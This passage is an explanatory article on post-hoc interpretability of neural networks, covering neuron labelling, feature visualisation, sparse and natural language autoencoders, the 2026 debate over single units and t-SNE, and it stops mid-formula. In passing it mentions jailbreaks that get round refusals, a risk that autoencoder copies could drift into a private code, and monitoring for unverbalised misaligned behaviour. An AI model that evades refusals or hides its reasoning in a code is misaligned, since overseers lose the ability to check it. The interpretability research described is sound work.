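# Post-hoc interpretability of neural networks and its limits for predicting behaviour on new inputs

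## What does it mean to interpret a neural network after training?

Post-hoc interpretability is the branch of machine learning research that studies neural networks after training. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, and training automatically sets those numbers so that the outputs fit a collection of examples. Nobody writes down the rule that the finished network follows, so its developers can look up every number in it and still be unable to say why it turned down a loan application or labelled a tumour malignant. Researchers try to explain such outputs by recording which internal parts become active on which inputs, describing or mapping those activations, and working out how the active parts combine into an output.

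People interpret trained neural networks to explain decisions the networks have already made and to predict their decisions on inputs nobody has examined yet. An interpretation can explain a past decision well and still be of little use for prediction. Finding out how often this happens takes experiments as well as argument.

### Layers, weights, units and activations

A neural network takes in numbers. A picture enters as the brightness of its pixels, a loan application as the fields of a table, and a text as a string of *tokens* (words or pieces of words), each converted into a list of numbers. These measurable parts of the input are its *input features*. The numbers then pass through a series of layers, and those between the input and the output are the *hidden layers*. Each layer contains *units*, which many papers call neurons. A unit multiplies each incoming number by a *weight*, adds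 up the results, adds a constant called a *bias*, and passes the sum through a fixed function. The most common function, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, leaves a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. The result is the unit's *activation*, and the unit *fires* on an input when its activation is clearly above zero.

After training, a network's weights and biases are fixed, but its activations change with every input. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) write the activations of layer l as a⁽ˡ⁾ = f⁽ˡ⁾(a⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾), where a⁽⁰⁾ is the input x and the activations of the last layer are the output. Later layers receive information about the input only through the activations of earlier layers, which is why interpretability researchers spend so much time studying activations.

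A unit does not always represent anything a person would recognise. Researchers therefore also speak of *learned features*, which are properties that the network itself represents, in a single unit or in a pattern across many. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) write in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* that language models probably store more learned features in a layer than the layer has units, by using overlapping patterns. One unit may then be part of dozens of unrelated features.

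### A network with three units

Real networks are too large to follow by hand, but a very small one shows all the parts at work. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, and three hidden units:

- h1 = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1)
- h2 = max(0, x1 − x2)
- h3 = max(0, x1 + x2 − 2.5)

The output is y = 2·h1 − h2 − 10·h3, and the network answers "yes" when y is above 0 and "no" otherwise.

The expression max(0, …) is the ReLU. Unit h1 has a weight of 1 on each input and a bias of −1, so it fires when the inputs add up to more than 1. Unit h2 fires when x1 is larger than x2. Unit h3 also adds the inputs, but its bias of −2.5 means it fires only when they add up to more than 2.5. In the output, h1 counts towards "yes", while h2 and h3 count towards "no". The weight on h3 is five times the size of the weight on h1. These weights were chosen by hand rather than learned in training.

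Suppose that an analyst has watched this network on four inputs.

| Input (x1, x2) | h1 | h2 | h3 | y | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | no |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | yes |

Someone with only the table would probably say that the network outputs "yes" when both inputs are 1, and that h1 is responsible. That is correct for all four rows. Unit h2 fires once, on an input for which the output would have been "no" anyway. Unit h3 has zero activation in every row, so the table doesn't show when it fires or how it affects the output.

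Most current language models are *transformers*, a design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need*. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token and updates it layer by layer, in two alternating steps. In the first step, *attention heads* bring in information from other positions in the text, or only from earlier positions if the model writes from left to right. A head computes a list of numbers called a query for the current token, and a key and a value for each available position. The better a key matches the query, the more of that position's value the head adds to the current token's list. Beckmann and Queloz give the example of "bank", where nearby words such as "water", "mud" and "fish" shift the representation towards a riverbank. The second step applies the formula max(0, xW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂ to each token's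 list x separately, where W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights and b₁ and b₂ are lists of biases. This is the three-unit network in matrix form, but the original transformer had twelve such steps with 2,048 units each, or 24,576 units in total, not counting its attention heads.

### Post-hoc interpretation and models built to be understood

A *post-hoc interpretation* is an account of a network obtained by analysing it after training, without changing how it is built. The alternative is to design the network to be understandable from the start, an approach that *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks* (2026) and many other papers call intrinsic. For instance, a concept bottleneck model first predicts a set of concepts that its designers named in advance, and in its strict form computes the final answer from those concepts alone.

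Researchers distinguish post-hoc from intrinsic interpretability in more than one way. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026) distinguishes them by whether interpretability comes before or after the model is fixed. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) uses a criterion called causal necessity. A method is intrinsic if the components that people can read belong to the computation, so that changing them changes the output. The two tests mostly agree. Editing a concept in a bottleneck model changes its answer, whereas rewording a description of h1 doesn't change the y that the toy network computes. The causal test is harder to apply when researchers switch off units in a finished network to see what changes. Those units belong to the computation,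 yet Gao and colleagues class such experiments as post-hoc, surely rightly, so timing is the safer criterion.

Interpreting a network after training doesn't reduce its performance, and it works on networks already in use. However, ordinary training rewards only good predictions, and *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points out that nothing in such training ties the terms of a later explanation to the quantities that drive the prediction. A post-hoc explanation may therefore sound right without matching what the network computes. Researchers call the degree of match *faithfulness*, and they have to establish it separately in each case.

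### The forms a post-hoc account can take

The standard list of forms comes from Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), an essay criticising papers that praised models as interpretable without saying what they meant. Lipton separated *transparency*, where a person can see how the model works, from post-hoc interpretation, which extracts useful information from a model without necessarily showing how it works. The three-unit network is transparent in the strictest sense, since anyone can work through the whole calculation in a minute. For models too complex to work through this way, Lipton listed four post-hoc forms: text, visualisation, local explanation and explanation by example.

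Text explanations describe a model's decision in words, often generated by a second model. In one system that Lipton describes, one model chose moves in a game and a second used the first model's state to produce a verbal explanation of the strategy. The developers had trained the second model to reproduce human players' explanations, so its output could be plausible but have little to do with why the first model chose its moves.

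Visualisations turn what the network has learned into pictures. One method, t-SNE, places the activations for many inputs on a plane so that close neighbours tend to stay close. Another method alters an image step by step to raise the activation of chosen units. When researchers at Google did this, dog faces appeared all over the picture, probably because the network had trained on many photographs of animals.

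A local explanation describes how a network behaves near a single input. The usual tool for images is the saliency map, which marks the pixels where a slight change would most affect the output. The same idea works on the toy network. From (1, 1), raising x2 by 0.1 lifts y from 2 to 2.2, while raising x1 by 0.1 lifts it only to 2.1, because h2 begins to fire. Near (1, 1), x2 therefore has twice the influence of x1. Near (0, 0), however, x2 has no influence, and raising x1 pushes y slightly below zero. Even in a network of three units, a local explanation can mislead anyone who takes it for a general one, as Lipton warns.

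Explanation by example explains an output by showing similar cases. For instance, a program that classifies a tumour as malignant might also show other tumours that it treats much like this one. Cases count as similar if their activations in the network are close together, though a person may not find them similar. The toy network has identical activations on (0, 0) and (0, 1), so each would count as an exact match for the other.

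Lipton classifies explanations by what the reader receives, while definitions from 2026 are based more on how the analyst obtained the explanation. Gambhir and colleagues divide post-hoc techniques into metric-based ones, which assign a number to some aspect of the model, such as the importance of an input feature, and distillation-based ones, which approximate the model with a simpler one. Lipton had put both saliency maps and LIME, a popular method that fits a simple linear model around one input, under local explanation, but in this newer scheme a saliency map is metric-based and LIME is distillation-based. Gao and colleagues divide the field into a behavioural level, where the analyst changes inputs and observes outputs, and an internal level, where the analyst examines activations.

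Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, defines post-hoc interpretability by its use of "an additional analytic method" and separates that analysis from the later step of wording its results for an audience. Under this definition, fitting a simpler model or testing what happens when a part changes counts as post-hoc, but just reading a rule that the model applies does not. Zhong also says that calling something a post-hoc interpretation does not guarantee its fidelity. This is a useful correction, because people tend to use "the explanation" to mean the true one.

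In the decade since Lipton's essay, *mechanistic interpretability* has blurred its distinction between transparency and post-hoc explanation, which Lipton allowed was not absolute. Mechanistic interpretability pursues what Lipton called transparency by trying to reverse-engineer the computation inside a network, but it is post-hoc because it usually starts from an already trained model. A description of how the network computes its output gives at least some basis for predicting its behaviour on a new input, and much more than a list of similar past cases does.

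### Three questions that need different evidence

Interpretability papers often treat three questions as one: what makes a unit fire, how the active units combine into an output, and what the network will do on inputs not yet seen. In the toy network, the column for h1 answers the first question for the inputs in the table. The second requires an experiment or a calculation. Setting h1 to zero on the input (1, 1) and leaving the rest unchanged lowers y from 2 to 0 and changes the "yes" to a "no", so h1 was responsible for that answer. Neither step involves any input outside the table.

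Joshi and colleagues use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causal claims to explain why an answer to one such question does not carry over to the next. The lowest rung covers associations, such as an output that tends to occur when a particular activation is high. The next covers interventions, which establish that changing the activation changes the output. The highest covers counterfactuals, which concern what would have happened on one particular occasion had something been different. Evidence from a lower rung is not enough to justify claims on a higher one. For example, if activations in some layer correlate with a chatbot's refusal of harmful requests, researchers can conclude that refusal can be predicted from that layer, but not that the layer produces it. If altering the layer makes the model refuse, they can conclude that the alteration works under the conditions tested,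 but not that it will work against new *jailbreaks*, which are prompts crafted to get round the refusal.

The counterfactual claims at the top of this ladder are still about old inputs. For example, an analyst might claim that a particular prompt would have met with a refusal if the activations had been different. Even if this is correct, the analyst can't use it to predict responses to other prompts without a general model of how the network's parts depend on one another. Causal theorists call the question of whether a finding transfers "transportability", and the analyst has to argue separately that it does.

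### Familiar, unfamiliar and held-out inputs

"New input" can mean a held-out input or an out-of-distribution input, and the two are often confused. A *held-out* input is one that the analyst keeps back from the analysis and uses only to test it. A *distribution* is the pattern of how often a source produces different kinds of input. An input is *in-distribution* if it is of the kind that the developers used for training or the analyst used for the analysis, and *out-of-distribution* if it is of a different kind. Suppose the toy network normally receives values between 0 and 1. Then (0.9, 0.8) could be a held-out input that is still in-distribution, while (2, 2) is out-of-distribution.

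Held-out inputs are usually in-distribution because, as Lipton notes, researchers typically split one pool of examples at random. *Held-out accuracy*, the share of held-out inputs on which a prediction is correct, therefore normally measures success on similar examples. It still tests prediction on unseen inputs. In the benchmark *Pando* (2026), an AI agent sees a model's decisions on ten random inputs, in some conditions along with the results of an interpretability tool, and must then predict the decisions on the remaining inputs. But the inputs a network receives in use seldom match the original pool. In *Toward Transparent AI* (2022), Räuker, Ho and colleagues observe that test sets typically miss some of these inputs, including ones designed to make the system fail.

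Using a model sometimes changes the data distribution. Lipton cites a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as lower risk. This was accurate in the hospital records because these patients had received more aggressive treatment and survived more often. If doctors used the model to decide whom to treat first, patients with asthma would receive less care, and the pattern behind the prediction would disappear.

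The same problem can affect the interpretation of a single unit. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, imagine a model that translates English into Spanish, where "the doctor" must be masculine or feminine. In its training data, every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. An analyst finds a unit that fires whenever the model chooses the masculine "el". The unit might detect doctors, which would mean the model infers gender from profession and has a bias, or it might detect men, which would be ordinary grammar. The analyst can't distinguish these readings with held-out sentences that resemble the training data, however many there are, and would need sentences about a woman who is a doctor or a man who is not.

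## How do researchers find out what makes a unit fire?

Beyond the first layer, a unit's weights multiply the activations of other units, so an analyst can rarely tell from the weights alone what the unit responds to. Researchers therefore run the network on many inputs, note which ones make the unit fire, and look for something those inputs share. In *Neuron Interpretation*, Feucht and Bau (2024) describe this as one of the early lines of work in interpretability.

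### Collecting the inputs that activate a unit most

The analyst passes a large collection of text through a language model and records the unit's activation at every token. A program sorts the tokens by activation and keeps the top twenty or so, each with some surrounding text. The analyst then reads these excerpts and writes a label for the unit. The procedure is the same for an image classifier, except that the analyst looks at photographs. In the toy network, the four inputs in the table can serve as the collection. The top input for h1 is (1, 1) and the top input for h2 is (1, 0). Unit h3 has no top input because it didn't fire on any of the four.

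A label that fits the inputs at the top of a unit's ranked list may not fit those further down. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) describes a language model unit that fires most strongly on text about the Titanic and more weakly on stories of other voyages and on steam engines, so its label depends on how far down the list the analyst reads. The unit also seemed to have several unrelated functions, but often it was firing just before the word "boat". The analysis tool did not show this because it used only the preceding text.

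A list of inputs also doesn't show how the rest of the network uses the activation. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) describes a 1988 study by Lehky and Sejnowski of a network that inferred shape from shading. Some of its units looked like edge detectors, based on the inputs that made them fire. Only their outgoing connections showed that they detected whether a surface was convex or concave.

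### Synthesising an input

Activation maximisation constructs an input instead of searching for one. If a(x) is the unit's activation on input x, the aim is to find

x* = arg max over x of [a(x) − λR(x)]

where R(x) is a penalty for images that look unnatural, and λ sets how heavily the penalty counts. The program starts from a random image and calculates how a slight change in each pixel would affect the activation. It then changes all the pixels a little in the direction that raises the activation, and repeats this hundreds of times. Researchers call the resulting picture a feature visualisation. The dog faces that Google's researchers obtained came from a procedure of this kind.

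Suppose both inputs to the toy network must lie between 0 and 1. Starting from (0.6, 0.6), where h1 is 0.2, the procedure raises both inputs until it reaches (1, 1), where h1 is 1. It finds no input that makes h3 fire, because h3 is zero everywhere in this range. If the inputs can go up to 2, the procedure can reach (2, 2), where h3 is 1.5, as long as it starts where h3 already fires. Synthesis can therefore reveal a response that no example in the collection produces, but the input it constructs may be unlike anything the network normally receives.

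Geirhos and colleagues tested whether a network processes synthesised images in the same way as photographs. They used the last layer of Inception-V1, an image classifier, because each unit there stands for a known class, such as crocodiles. If the network processes synthesised and photographed crocodiles in the same way, both should activate roughly the same units in earlier layers. The researchers measured this with a rank correlation, scaled so that 1 is the similarity between photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. The score was close to 0 throughout the first two-thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. In many of the layers where it was close to 0, the activations for photographs of crocodiles were no more similar to those for synthesised crocodiles than to those for photographs of flowers or pizza. A synthesised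 image can therefore activate the right unit even though the network processes it differently from photographs in most of the earlier layers.

The same team looked for silent units, which have zero activation on every training image. In three versions of ResNet, another image classifier, between 2.28% and 4.36% of units were silent, while Inception-V1 had only 11 silent units. The researchers also synthesised images for silent channels (groups of units that apply the same weights at different positions), and these looked just like the images for ordinary channels. So a synthesised image of what would activate a unit is no evidence that the network ever uses that unit on real images.

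Geirhos and colleagues also proved a limit on what anyone can predict from such pictures. Let f be a unit's activation as a function of the input. A perfect visualisation would supply four things: the input with the highest activation, the input with the lowest, and the activation at each. Someone who knows only these can guess halfway between the two activations for any new input and be wrong by at most (f_max − f_min)/2. No method can guarantee a smaller error, because for any rule that turns the four items into predictions, and any f, there is another function with the same four items for which the rule's largest error is at least this large. This holds for neural networks in general, for networks fitted to training data, and even for functions that only ever increase. A second theorem shows that the four items aren't even enough to guarantee a correct answer about whether a new input's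 activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

The toy network shows why. With inputs between 0 and 1, h1 has its highest activation, 1, at (1, 1) and its lowest, 0, at (0, 0). So does a different unit, g = max(0, 10·x1 + 10·x2 − 19). At (0.9, 0.9), however, h1 is 0.8 and g is 0. An analyst who had seen only the extremes could not tell the two units apart.

The theorems concern worst-case guarantees, so they don't show that visualisations are useless in practice, and Geirhos and colleagues say the technique is not a dead end. An analyst needs to know more about the function, however. If it is a straight line in one variable, for example, the extremes determine the rest of it. The team also found a modest correlation, with a magnitude of 0.36, between how straight the first steps of the optimisation were and how well people could interpret the unit. They call this very preliminary evidence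 that simpler units are easier to understand.

### Matching units to labelled concepts

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) measures what a unit responds to by counting pixels, rather than relying on an analyst's impression. The method needs images in which people have marked the pixels belonging to each of many concepts, such as dogs, grass or stripes. It applies to convolutional networks, which compute the same unit at every position in an image, producing a map of its activations.

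For each unit, the method first sets a threshold that only the top 0.5% of its activations exceed. It enlarges each activation map to the size of the image and marks the pixels above the threshold. Finally, it compares the marked area M with the area L that people labelled as a given concept, using a score called intersection over union:

IoU = (pixels in both M and L) / (pixels in M or L or both)

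The score uses pixel counts totalled over all images. If M covers 1,000 pixels, the labelled dogs cover 1,500 and the two share 500, the score is 500/2,000, or 0.25. Researchers label the unit with the highest-scoring concept if that score is above 0.04. A unit can pass this threshold even if its marked area and the labelled area barely overlap.

Network dissection is repeatable and requires no human judgement once the labels exist. But it can only return a concept that somebody put on the list, and it can't separate two concepts that always cover the same pixels, the same problem as with men and doctors in the translation example. As Geirhos and colleagues point out, it also takes no account of a unit's outgoing connections.

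### Letting language models write and test the descriptions

A large language model has far too many units for people to label. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), then at OpenAI, automated the work in *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models*. They gave GPT-4 excerpts of text along with a unit's activation at each token, and GPT-4 wrote a short description of what the unit responded to. GPT-4 then received only this description and some further text, and estimated the unit's activation at each token. The score was the correlation between the simulated activations s and the real ones a:

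score = cov(s, a) / (σₛ · σₐ)

Here cov is the covariance, which is positive when the simulated and actual activations rise and fall together, and σ is the standard deviation. A score of 1 means that the simulation tracks the unit perfectly, apart from its scale, while 0 means that the description is no help. This test is better than accepting a label because it sounds right, since a wrong description can score badly. However, it uses text much like the text the description came from.

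The early results were poor. Cammarata, who started the OpenAI project, recalls that about 1.7% of units counted as interpretable by its most generous measure. Human raters did little better with a small one-layer language model. In Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), the median unit scored 0 out of 14, which meant that the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it.

In 2024 Choi and colleagues at Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, trained smaller open models to write and test descriptions of units, and applied them to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. These descriptions cover when a unit fires, which may be less informative than its effect on the output. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found a unit in this model that adds the token "John" when the subject is either John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, or the writer of the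 fourth Gospel. The unit's automated description doesn't mention John.

The strongest results so far come from *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a study by the company Goodfire. The researchers had AI agents run experiments on units of the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and describe what makes each one fire. They then tested the descriptions in three ways. In the first test, a judge model given only a unit's description was 95% accurate at telling random text from passages in which the unit fires. In the second, the researchers switched a unit off, which makes the model's predictions worse, and then filled in activations simulated from the description. This undid 73% of the damage that the method could at best repair. In the third, a model used the descriptions to write text that made units fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion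 tokens.

The 95% can't be compared with the 1.7% from 2023, which is a share of units, not a rate of correct predictions. Random text is also an easy contrast. If a unit responds only to penalty shoot-outs, a description as vague as "something about sport" would still pass. It would fail only if the judge also saw passages about other parts of football. The simulation is the harder test, but its result applies to the range of strong activations. The text-writing test is perhaps the most interesting of the three for prediction, because the model had to go beyond the recorded examples. It brings back activation maximisation, with inputs that people can read.

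### Units that respond to unrelated things

Researchers call a unit *polysemantic* if it responds to several seemingly unrelated things. The best-known example is a unit in Inception-V1 that fired on both cat faces and the fronts of cars. For years the leading explanation was *superposition*, the hypothesis that a network represents more learned features than it has units by giving each feature its own direction in activation space. An n-dimensional space can hold only n directions at exact right angles to each other, but it can hold many more that are nearly at right angles.

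Two units can represent three features this way if their activations can be negative. Let feature A be the pattern (1, 0), B the pattern (−0.5, 0.87) and C the pattern (−0.5, −0.87). To read off a feature, a later layer multiplies the activations by that feature's pattern, adds up the results and replaces a negative total with zero. If only A is present, this gives the correct readings of 1 for A and 0 for B and C. If A and B are both present, the activations add up to (0.5, 0.87), and the later layer reads both features at half strength. The scheme therefore works well only if the features rarely occur together. Because the first unit responds to all three features, its activity is hard to interpret on its own.

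Polysemanticity and superposition are different, though writers often treat them as the same thing. *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026), for example, describes superposition as single units responding to mixtures of unrelated patterns. The post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives three ways a unit can be polysemantic without any superposition. In the simplest, the network has no more features than units, but the features don't line up with the units. If two units store one feature as (1, 1) and another as (1, −1), each unit responds to both features, but the features are at right angles, so they don't interfere. An analyst could separate them just by changing the axes.

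Some evidence suggests that other axes can work better than units for explaining a network. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compares the units of AlexNet, an early image classifier, with its principal components, the directions in which activations vary most. Explanations based on the components reflected the network's function more completely and were easier for people to understand.

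### Sparse autoencoders

If superposition is right, researchers need a way to recover the hidden features, and from 2023 the standard tool was the sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that takes in a layer's activations h, converts them into a longer list of feature strengths f, and rebuilds the activations from that list:

f = max(0, W₁h + b₁)

ĥ = W₂f + b₂

Each column of W₂ is the pattern of activations belonging to one feature, and together the columns form a dictionary. Training minimises

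loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ · Σ fᵢ

where the first term is the error in the rebuilt activations. The second is a penalty on the total strength of the features, which pushes the autoencoder to rebuild each activation from only a few of them. (The columns of W₂ have a fixed length, since otherwise the autoencoder could escape the penalty by shrinking f and enlarging W₂.) In the example with two units and three features, a dictionary with three entries could recover A, B and C.

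Training doesn't label the features, so researchers still have to collect the inputs that activate each one most strongly and describe them. These are the same methods used for units, and they have the same weaknesses. The rebuilt activations also lose information. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024), Bushnaq estimated that replacing one layer's activations with the output of a state-of-the-art sparse autoencoder made a language model about as good as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Tracing a computation through the dictionary would mean replacing the activations of several layers.

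Researchers who argued for dictionaries also assumed that dictionaries describe a model's activity in fewer parts than its units do. But in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, a study involving Transluce, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that the units in the MLP, the second step of each transformer layer, were as sparse a basis as the features of sparse autoencoders.

### Turning an activation into text and back

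A dictionary restricts the analyst to a fixed list of features. In May 2026 Anthropic introduced the natural language autoencoder, which has no such list. Anthropic's plain-language introduction, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), says the motivation was that earlier tools produce complex outputs that themselves need interpreting. The method describes the activations of a whole layer at one token, not those of a single unit.

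Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built it from two copies of the language model under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives an activation h and writes a few paragraphs of text z. The second, the reconstructor, receives only the text and tries to recover the activation. Training minimises the average of

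‖h − AR(z)‖²

where AR(z) is the reconstructor's output. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward the smaller the error. Quality is the share of variance explained, which is 0 if the reconstructor can do no better than the average activation and 1 if it is perfect. The finished systems reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This objective doesn't require the text to be readable or related to the activation's meaning, so in principle the two copies could end up using a private code. To prevent this, the team first trained both on summaries written by another model, which alone brought the variance explained to about 0.3 to 0.4, and then penalised the verbaliser for drifting too far. The explanations stayed readable and became more informative as training continued.

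These explanations also contain false details. For a text about a historical dynasty, an explanation might mention a king who doesn't appear in it. This is probably because naming another king from the same dynasty still gives the reconstructor nearly the right activation, so training does little to discourage the error. The team found that the false details usually fit the text's theme, and that a claim repeated over several neighbouring tokens is more likely to be true.

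Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested some explanations by intervening on the model's activations. When Claude Opus 4.6 completed a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the explanation at the end of that line referred to a rabbit before the model had written the word. The researchers edited the explanation to refer to a mouse, converted both versions into activations and added the difference to the model's own activations. When the added difference was strong enough, the model stopped rhyming on "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The intervention worked only about half the time, and some of the resulting lines were odd, but it shows that the explanation captured something the model was using, at least for this couplet.

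### The 2026 dispute over single units

By 2026 researchers had spent years building tools to get around polysemantic units. In an October 2026 essay, Cammarata argued, as a working hypothesis, that most units had been legible all along and that researchers had misread the classic examples. Goodfire sells interpretability products, so it has a commercial interest in this being true. But Cammarata also helped find the original examples of polysemanticity, and retracts part of that work in the essay.

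Under the new interpretation, the unit for cats and cars responded to a V shape that both share. Almost none of the units in the last layer of Inception-V1 had been easy to interpret, which Cammarata attributes to design flaws that later architectures fixed. With such improvements and no change in size or training data, 99–100% of the units in that layer became easy to interpret.

Cammarata reports preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B. A unit's activation in such models can be strongly positive or negative, and the audits count each sign, or "pole", separately. Roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related ones, and 2–4% remained unexplained. Cammarata attributes most of the apparent disorder to "recursive generalisation", in which a unit acquires offshoots as it develops. One unit first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which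 doesn't contain "iy".

The 90% figure depends heavily on what counts as one job, as Cammarata acknowledges. An analyst who already knows what a unit responds to can often find some connection between those things, so the claim is hard to refute from a list of top examples. Watching units during training is a better test, because if the claim is right, each new response should be closely related to one the unit already has. Cammarata reports seeing this in the least legible units of a retrained Inception-V1. Even so, it is easier to explain why a unit that responded to "diy" came to respond to "do it yourself" than to predict what it will respond to next.

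Two posts of 23 November, written under Anthropic's fellowship programme, supply more systematic evidence. In the first, Shone and Dunlap examined what a unit contributes to the output as well as what makes it fire. An MLP unit adds a fixed list of numbers, multiplied by its activation, to the list that the transformer keeps for each token. They read these contributions with the J-lens, a technique from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) that identifies the concepts a model is ready to put into words. A unit added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This figure covers only what a unit adds, so the unit for "John", which fires on two unrelated subjects, still counts as consistent because it adds the same word each time.

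The second post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), tested whether single units are useful. Units chosen to detect harmful text generally did so better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Using units to steer the model's behaviour worked about as well as using trained methods.

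Tigges and colleagues also report that only a few units matter for any given token. When they kept the strongest 7.8% of the units they were studying on each token and set the rest to zero, the model's loss, which measures how far off its predictions are, rose by only 2.9%. They acknowledge that some units are genuinely polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things.

That figure comes from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 models. With the same 2.9% rise in loss allowed, larger models needed a smaller share of their units but a larger number. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% between the smallest and largest models, while the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose in three other families, by factors of 1.4 to 6.1. Each of the 286,000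 units could still have a clear description, but an analyst would have to combine a great many descriptions to explain one prediction of a large model.

Goodfire's model also contains "experts", which are blocks of units that receive only the tokens a router sends them. In two other models of this type, inneratom-ai found that much of the units' apparent selectivity came from how tokens were grouped before reaching them. It is not yet known whether this applies to Goodfire's model.

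Other critics doubt that the new reading changes much. The news article *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), which draws on reporting by MIT Technology Review, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's inner workings. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks which texts Goodfire used and suggests trying the descriptions on gibberish, jailbreaks and patterns that the model must learn from the prompt. This objection is more serious for predicting behaviour, because a description can be accurate on ordinary text and fail on these inputs.

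The two sides may also be talking about different parts of the model. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects superposition in the residual stream, the list of numbers kept for each token, but not in the MLP units. Linsefors argues that the residual stream needs compression much more, and that superposition everywhere would create too much interference. If that is right, single units are a reasonable place to start in the MLP, but researchers will still need dictionaries or something similar for the residual stream.

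In November 2026 Neuronpedia, a public site for browsing the insides of models, announced on its blog, *The Residual Stream*, that it had added 8.6 million units from nine models. Anthropic's interpretability team, however, has turned away from decomposing whole networks, which was its main aim for years. According to Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, the team now concentrates on nearer-term safety work, such as monitoring models for misaligned behaviour that they don't put into words.

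### Features of the activations and features of the model

*Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a post from Apollo Research, raises a more basic objection that applies to both dictionaries and single units. It distinguishes features of the activations, which are patterns that help to describe the activations compactly, from features of the model, which are the patterns that the model's own computations use. An analyst who studies each layer's activations in isolation will probably find features of the activations, because activations also reflect regularities in the data that later layers may ignore.

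A sparse autoencoder is open to this objection because its loss rewards only compact and accurate reconstruction of the activations. A natural language autoencoder also learns by reconstruction, so a good score doesn't establish that the model uses what the text describes. The post names some methods that capture more of the model's computation, such as the transcoder, which learns to compute a layer's output from its input instead of copying the activations at one point. Switching units off, as Tigges and colleagues and Shone and Dunlap did, also partly answers the objection because it tests whether the rest of the model depends on those units.

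In the toy network, h3 is zero on all four inputs in the table, so a dictionary with one entry for h1 and one for h2 reconstructs every activation perfectly. The best dictionary for these activations therefore leaves out h3, even though h3 has the largest weight in the output.

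## What does a t-SNE map of activations show?

A t-SNE map shows which inputs produce similar activations across all the units of a layer, whereas the description of a unit or a dictionary entry covers only one part of the layer. Van der Maaten and Hinton introduced the method, t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding, in 2008. Each point on the map usually represents one input, although researchers also use t-SNE to group trained models by their outputs.

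In the toy network, the four inputs in the table produce only three different sets of activations, which form a triangle that can be drawn accurately on paper. But a layer of 512 units places each input in a 512-dimensional space, and no flat drawing can preserve all the distances between thousands of such points. t-SNE is designed to preserve only which points are neighbours, so it loses most of the distances.

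### How the algorithm works

Let a₁, …, aₙ be a layer's activations on n inputs. For each point i, t-SNE first converts the distances to all other points into probabilities:

p(j|i) = exp(−‖aᵢ − aⱼ‖² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−‖aᵢ − aₖ‖² / 2σᵢ²)

The sum runs over every point k other than i. The numerator is a Gaussian weight that falls quickly with distance, at a rate set by the width σᵢ. The denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a point has only two neighbours, at squared distances 1 and 4, and σᵢ² is 1. The weights are exp(−0.5) = 0.607 and exp(−2) = 0.135, so the probabilities are about 0.82 and 0.18.

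The analyst doesn't choose the widths directly but sets one number for the whole map, the *perplexity*. For each point, the program searches for the σᵢ at which

2^H = perplexity, where H = −Σⱼ p(j|i) · log₂ p(j|i)

H is the entropy of the probabilities, which measures how widely they are spread. If a point's probabilities were split equally among 30 others, its perplexity would be 30, so perplexity is roughly the effective number of neighbours. In the example with two neighbours, it is about 1.6. Typical settings are between 5 and 50. σᵢ is smaller for points in crowded regions than for points in sparse ones.

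The two probabilities for a pair usually differ, so t-SNE combines them:

pᵢⱼ = (p(j|i) + p(i|j)) / 2n

It then needs a matching measure for the map. If mᵢ is the position of point i on the plane, the similarity of two points there is

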